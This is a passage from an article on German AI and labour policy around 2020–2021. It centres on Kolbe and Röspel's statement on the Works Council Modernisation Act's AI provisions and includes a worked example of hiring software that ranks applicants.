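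Hansjörg Durz of the Union said that the coalition had already begun, citing a reform of competition law to limit the power of large technology companies and a planned clause to give researchers access to data from social networks. The competition reform is doubtful evidence of the commission's influence, because a separate expert commission had recommended extensive changes in September 2019.

The federal government published its updated AI strategy in December 2020, about a month after the debate. It said that responsible AI for the common good should become the trademark of "AI Made in Europe" (Bundesregierung, 2020), which is very close to Kolbe's selling point. It made pandemics and sustainability priorities for new initiatives and promised better conditions for human-centred AI. It also announced that its AI observatory, which monitors the effects of AI on work and society, would publish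 its first indicators in 2021. Planned spending up to 2025 rose by 2 billion euros to 5 billion.

Much of this matches the report but may not have come from it. The coalition had decided on the extra money in June 2020, months before the commission finished, and the observatory already existed when the work group referred to it. In the introduction to the update, the government credited seven of its own expert forums, on subjects including health, mobility and the rules for human-centred AI, and did not mention the commission. Ministries may still have used the commission's work, as the government had indicated in its reply to the Greens.

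Health data took much longer. The health ministry (BMG) later credited the Digital Act and the Health Data Use Act with preparing German health care for AI. The German Hospital Federation (DKG, 2025) agreed that the Health Data Use Act makes it easier to train AI on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. But it called the act only a first step towards a broad collection of data over time, because the act so far provides only for linking routine data with cancer registries. The act lets hospitals reuse their own patients' data for research, but in October 2025 they were still waiting for lawmakers to clarify whether that includes training AI.

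## Her statement on works councils and AI, May 2021

On 21 May 2021 the Bundestag passed the Works Council Modernisation Act (*Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*). Kolbe and Röspel commented on it that day in a joint press release, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Betriebsräte* (2021). The party printed their comment as a single joint quotation, so no sentence can be attributed to Kolbe alone. Röspel probably supplied much of the content. He had chaired the commission's group on work, in which she was a deputy member, and in September 2020 he had already named co-determination as one of the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's instruments for shaping AI at work. But the whole comment was also issued in Kolbe's name, and she worked on labour policy in committee. The party still listed her as chair of the commission, almost seven months after she had handed over its final report. She did not speak in the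 Bundestag's debate on the Act.

Kolbe and Röspel were glad that the Act took up some of the commission's recommendations but would have liked more. They wrote that AI had long been omnipresent in many firms, in production as well as in choosing staff. The commission's figures suggest it was less widespread. In 2020, 6 percent of firms were using or introducing AI, and another 22 percent were testing it or at least planning to, according to the Bundestag's summary on work. Most works councils therefore got the new rules before their firms used AI.

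### What works councils could already do

The Works Constitution Act of 1972 gives works councils rights that vary widely in strength. On some matters, the employer only has to inform the council. On others, it has to consult the council but can then decide alone. On matters subject to co-determination, the employer needs the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with members from both sides and a neutral chair decides.

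The most important co-determination right over technology, in section 87, covers devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The labour courts apply it to any device capable of such monitoring, which includes a great deal of ordinary software. Carl-Julius Cronenberg of the FDP objected to this in the debate, arguing that people buy a bread knife to cut bread and not to intimidate the household help.

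In a legal opinion for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, Wedde (2020) also examined works councils' rights over conduct at work, health protection, staff questionnaires and firms' guidelines for selecting people. According to AlgorithmWatch (2020), however, no co-determination right covered "people analytics", software that evaluates data about employees, so a works council could sign an agreement on it but could not force the employer to do so. AlgorithmWatch also expected that many employers would be unable to give works councils the legally required information because the software's suppliers would not release it.

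These rights exist only where employees have elected a works council. In 2019, about 9 percent of eligible workplaces in western Germany and 10 percent in the east had one, according to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021). Large firms are more likely to have one, so the share of employees represented was higher, at about 41 percent in the west and 36 percent in the east.

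### What the Act added

Kolbe and Röspel welcomed four changes that concern AI or training. Only one of them involves co-determination in the strict sense.

| Section | What the two welcomed | What the Act provides | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80(3) | Outside experts on AI | An expert counts as necessary when the works council has to assess AI | Access to advice |
| 90(1) no. 3 | A say in the design of AI applications | Employers' duty to discuss planned work processes expressly includes AI | Information and consultation |
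| 95(2a) | Joint decisions on selection guidelines when an AI system does the selecting | Existing rights also apply when AI helps to draw up the guidelines | Co-determination |
| 96(1a) | A new right of initiative on training | Either side can ask the conciliation board to mediate | Consultation with mediation |

Before 2021, works councils had to show that they needed an expert before they could call one in. The Act removes that requirement for AI. Works councils must still agree with the employer on the expert and the fee, and the two sides may also agree on a permanent expert. The government estimated that only 1,371 works councils a year would use the easier access, out of 108,000 workplaces with a works council, and that each would need one day of advice at 833 euros.

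Cronenberg thought the change strengthened works councils only on paper. He expected long arguments over what counts as AI and who counts as an expert, when firms needed quick decisions. He had a point about AI, because the Act does not define it. Jutta Krellmann of Die Linke asked why the Act made experts easier to obtain only for AI.

The "say" in design is weaker than it sounds, because an employer who has listened to the works council's objections may go ahead anyway. Employers already had to inform and consult works councils when planning work processes, and the government described the reference to AI as a clarification. Later in the statement, Kolbe and Röspel wrote that works councils should "not only" share in deciding how firms use AI, as if the Act had already given them a share in that decision. Section 87 gave them one before the Act for systems that can monitor employees, but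 section 90 does not give them one for other systems.

Their description of selection guidelines, which set the criteria by which a firm hires, transfers or dismisses people, also goes further than the Act. The two wrote that works councils share in the decision even when a firm uses an AI system to make the selection itself. The Act covers AI used in *drawing up* the guidelines, for example when a program develops the criteria. A program that applies criteria written by people is a different case, although the works council already had a right over those criteria.

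Works councils could already make proposals on training. The Act lets them or the employer call in the conciliation board if they cannot agree, but the board cannot impose a solution in these disputes. The commission's work group had wanted works councils to have rights of initiative and co-determination on further training. Krellmann criticised the board's limited role, but Kolbe and Röspel did not mention it among their disappointments.

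They also welcomed permanent permission for works councils to meet and vote by video. The Bundestag amended other parts of the bill, for instance lowering the voting age in works council elections from 18 to 16. But the *Gesetz zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit in einer digitalen Arbeitswelt* (2021), as passed, contains the government's AI provisions unchanged.

### What they wanted and did not get

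Kolbe and Röspel also wanted works councils to follow an AI system after its introduction, to be able to prevent discriminatory results, and to have a co-determination right that adequately covered "the entire networked process" in the company. They argued that works councils would then create trust in AI among employees. Kolbe had made a similar argument about care in 2019, when she said that people would accept AI if they could refuse it.

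The first and third wishes come almost directly from the commission's work group. The group's majority wanted co-determination to cover the development, use and further development of AI systems. It wanted employees and their representatives to help define a system's goals and configuration, and later to help evaluate and operate it. It also wanted them to influence the amount and intensity of work that results from working with machines.

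The technical reason is that a learning system keeps adapting as it processes data. Its initial configuration is only a starting point, as the commission explained in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprinted. A works council that approves such a system once may therefore be dealing with a rather different one a year later. Some products do not keep learning in use, but suppliers update those too.

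On discrimination, Kolbe and Röspel went beyond the group's summary. The majority had made suppliers and users of recruitment software responsible for ensuring good data and ruling out discrimination caused by the system. It also wanted people to keep making staffing decisions and firms to tell those affected what a system was for and how it used their data. Kolbe and Röspel wanted the works council to be able to intervene if the firm failed in these duties. This seems sensible, since the employer would otherwise mostly check itself, but the statement gives no procedure for it.

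The summary records only the majority's view, so it does not prove that the Union's members supported these recommendations. Schröder, the trade unionist on the commission, nevertheless judged that the commission had fully met ver.di's demands for early involvement of employees and for support and advice to works councils. The Act came closer to the commission's text on advice than on involvement.

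### The Union's reasons

Kolbe and Röspel wrote that the Union had blocked the wider co-determination right, but did not say when or why. The three Union speakers in the final debate did not explain it either, according to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Stenografischer Bericht 231. Sitzung* (2021).

Stephan Stracke supported easier access to outside experts but assumed that a works council would first look for expertise inside the firm. He stressed that co-determination works only through cooperation and called the bill carefully balanced. Marc Biadacz praised the use of both internal and external expertise.

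Speaking about mobile work, Peter Weiß said that the employer should decide whether to introduce it, while the works council should have a say in how. This principle may help to explain the Union's position. Applied to AI, it would rule out a works council veto over buying a system, but not obviously a role in checking the system afterwards, because that concerns how the firm uses it.

The evidence that the bill was weakened is better than the evidence of why. Marco Bülow, who belonged to no party group, pointed out that a "works council strengthening act" had turned into a "modernisation act", and blamed the Union. The independent council that reviews the costs of bills still used the old name in its opinion. The DGB (2021), Germany's trade union confederation, welcomed the bill's aims on AI but complained that the cabinet's version fell short of the labour ministry's draft. This fits Kolbe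 and Röspel's account but does not confirm it for their particular demand.

The SPD's labour politicians sounded more satisfied. Two weeks earlier, in a press release from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2021), they had promised better co-determination rights on the use of AI. In the final debate, Kerstin Tack said the Act strengthened co-determination "especially" on AI and clearly went beyond the coalition agreement. The Union may well have felt it had already conceded enough.

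The coalition and the Greens voted for the Act, the AfD and the FDP voted against it, and Die Linke abstained. Beate Müller-Gemmeke of the Greens said the Act went in the right direction but lacked courage. She wanted real co-determination over staffing plans and workload, close to what the commission's work group had asked for.

### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm with 600 employees buys software that scores job applications and passes the 20 highest-ranked applicants to its recruiters. The firm must tell the works council while it is still planning and discuss the effects on work in the personnel department. The works council may bring in an expert without proving that it needs one, once it and the firm have agreed on the expert and the fee.

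The works council's position is strongest on the selection criteria. If the firm sets the software to favour certain degrees or years of experience, those rules are probably a selection guideline and need the council's consent. The new section 95(2a) is meant to secure the same right if the software derives the criteria itself, for example from records of past hires. In slides for employers, Osborne Clarke (2025) also treated section 95 as the source of works councils' powers over AI in job applications. The monitoring right in section 87 fits less well because outside applicants are not yet employees, but it could still apply if the software records how the recruiters work.

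Suppose that 80 of 200 applicants are women, but only three women reach the top 20. A ranking unrelated to sex would be expected to put about eight there. The gap is a good reason to look into the software, though it does not prove discrimination. Under the Act, the works council can ask for information and raise the matter with the employer. It can also take a gross breach of equal-treatment law to court and refuse consent to an individual hire on certain legal grounds. Refusing consent would block that hire but would not correct the ranking. If the works council had negotiated regular checks when it agreed to the criteria, it could insist on them. Otherwise, the Act gives it no general right to have the software changed or switched off.

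Under Kolbe and Röspel's proposal, the works council would have followed the rankings from the beginning and could have acted on the result. Depending on how the proposal was carried out, the council might have been able to demand a correction and go to the conciliation board if the firm refused. It would also have needed figures on all 200 applicants and enough information about the software to find the cause, so secretive suppliers would still have been a problem.

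The rejected applicants may have a remedy of their own under data protection law. The conference report *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht* (Buschmann and Klee, 2025) refers to a December 2023 European Court of Justice ruling on credit scores. It reports the view that merely producing a ranking may already count as an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts.

### Since 2021

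The Act came into force on 18 June 2021. The Handelsverband Bayern, a trade association, immediately complained of legal uncertainty about the new rights on AI in its *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz (BRMG)* (2021). The DGFP, an association for personnel management, later noted that the EU's AI Act, unlike the German one, defines AI. Its definition emphasizes a system's ability to learn from data and draw conclusions with some independence. Employers and works councils can refer to this definition, although it does not automatically apply to the German Act.

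The government promised to evaluate the Act after five years, including whether it helps works councils deal with information technology. The research institute IAW is carrying out this study with a partner institute and describes it in *Evaluation of the Works Council Modernisation Act (BRModG)*. Until the results are published, there is little basis for saying how often works councils have used the expert rule or whether it has changed any decisions. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, describes AI as an increasingly important topic in co-determination.

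The dispute of 2021 has continued. In a 2025 resolution, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, judged that the Act had made a start but that the law on works councils no longer met the needs of a digital workplace (Bundesrat 2025). Südwesttextil, a textile employers' association, objected that the resolution would greatly extend co-determination when firms needed simpler and faster procedures. Co-determination over the introduction and design of AI was still among the reform topics when the law professor Martina Benecke gave her talk *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG* in Berlin in February 2026 (Benecke 2026).

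Firms and works councils can also agree on more than the law requires. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) is a guide to writing such agreements on AI. The law firm Covington advises employers to check early whether they must involve the works council, and names recruitment as one of the uses of AI that are spreading (*German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)*, 2026).

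The EU's AI Act classes software for filtering or evaluating job applicants as high-risk, and Article 26 adds a duty for employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. A separate paragraph covers other people about whom such systems help to make decisions, such as outside applicants. In February 2026, Mayer Brown (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general start date. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so the duty may begin later. For the works council in the example, the duty would add little to section 90, which already requires the employer to inform it at the planning stage and to consult it.
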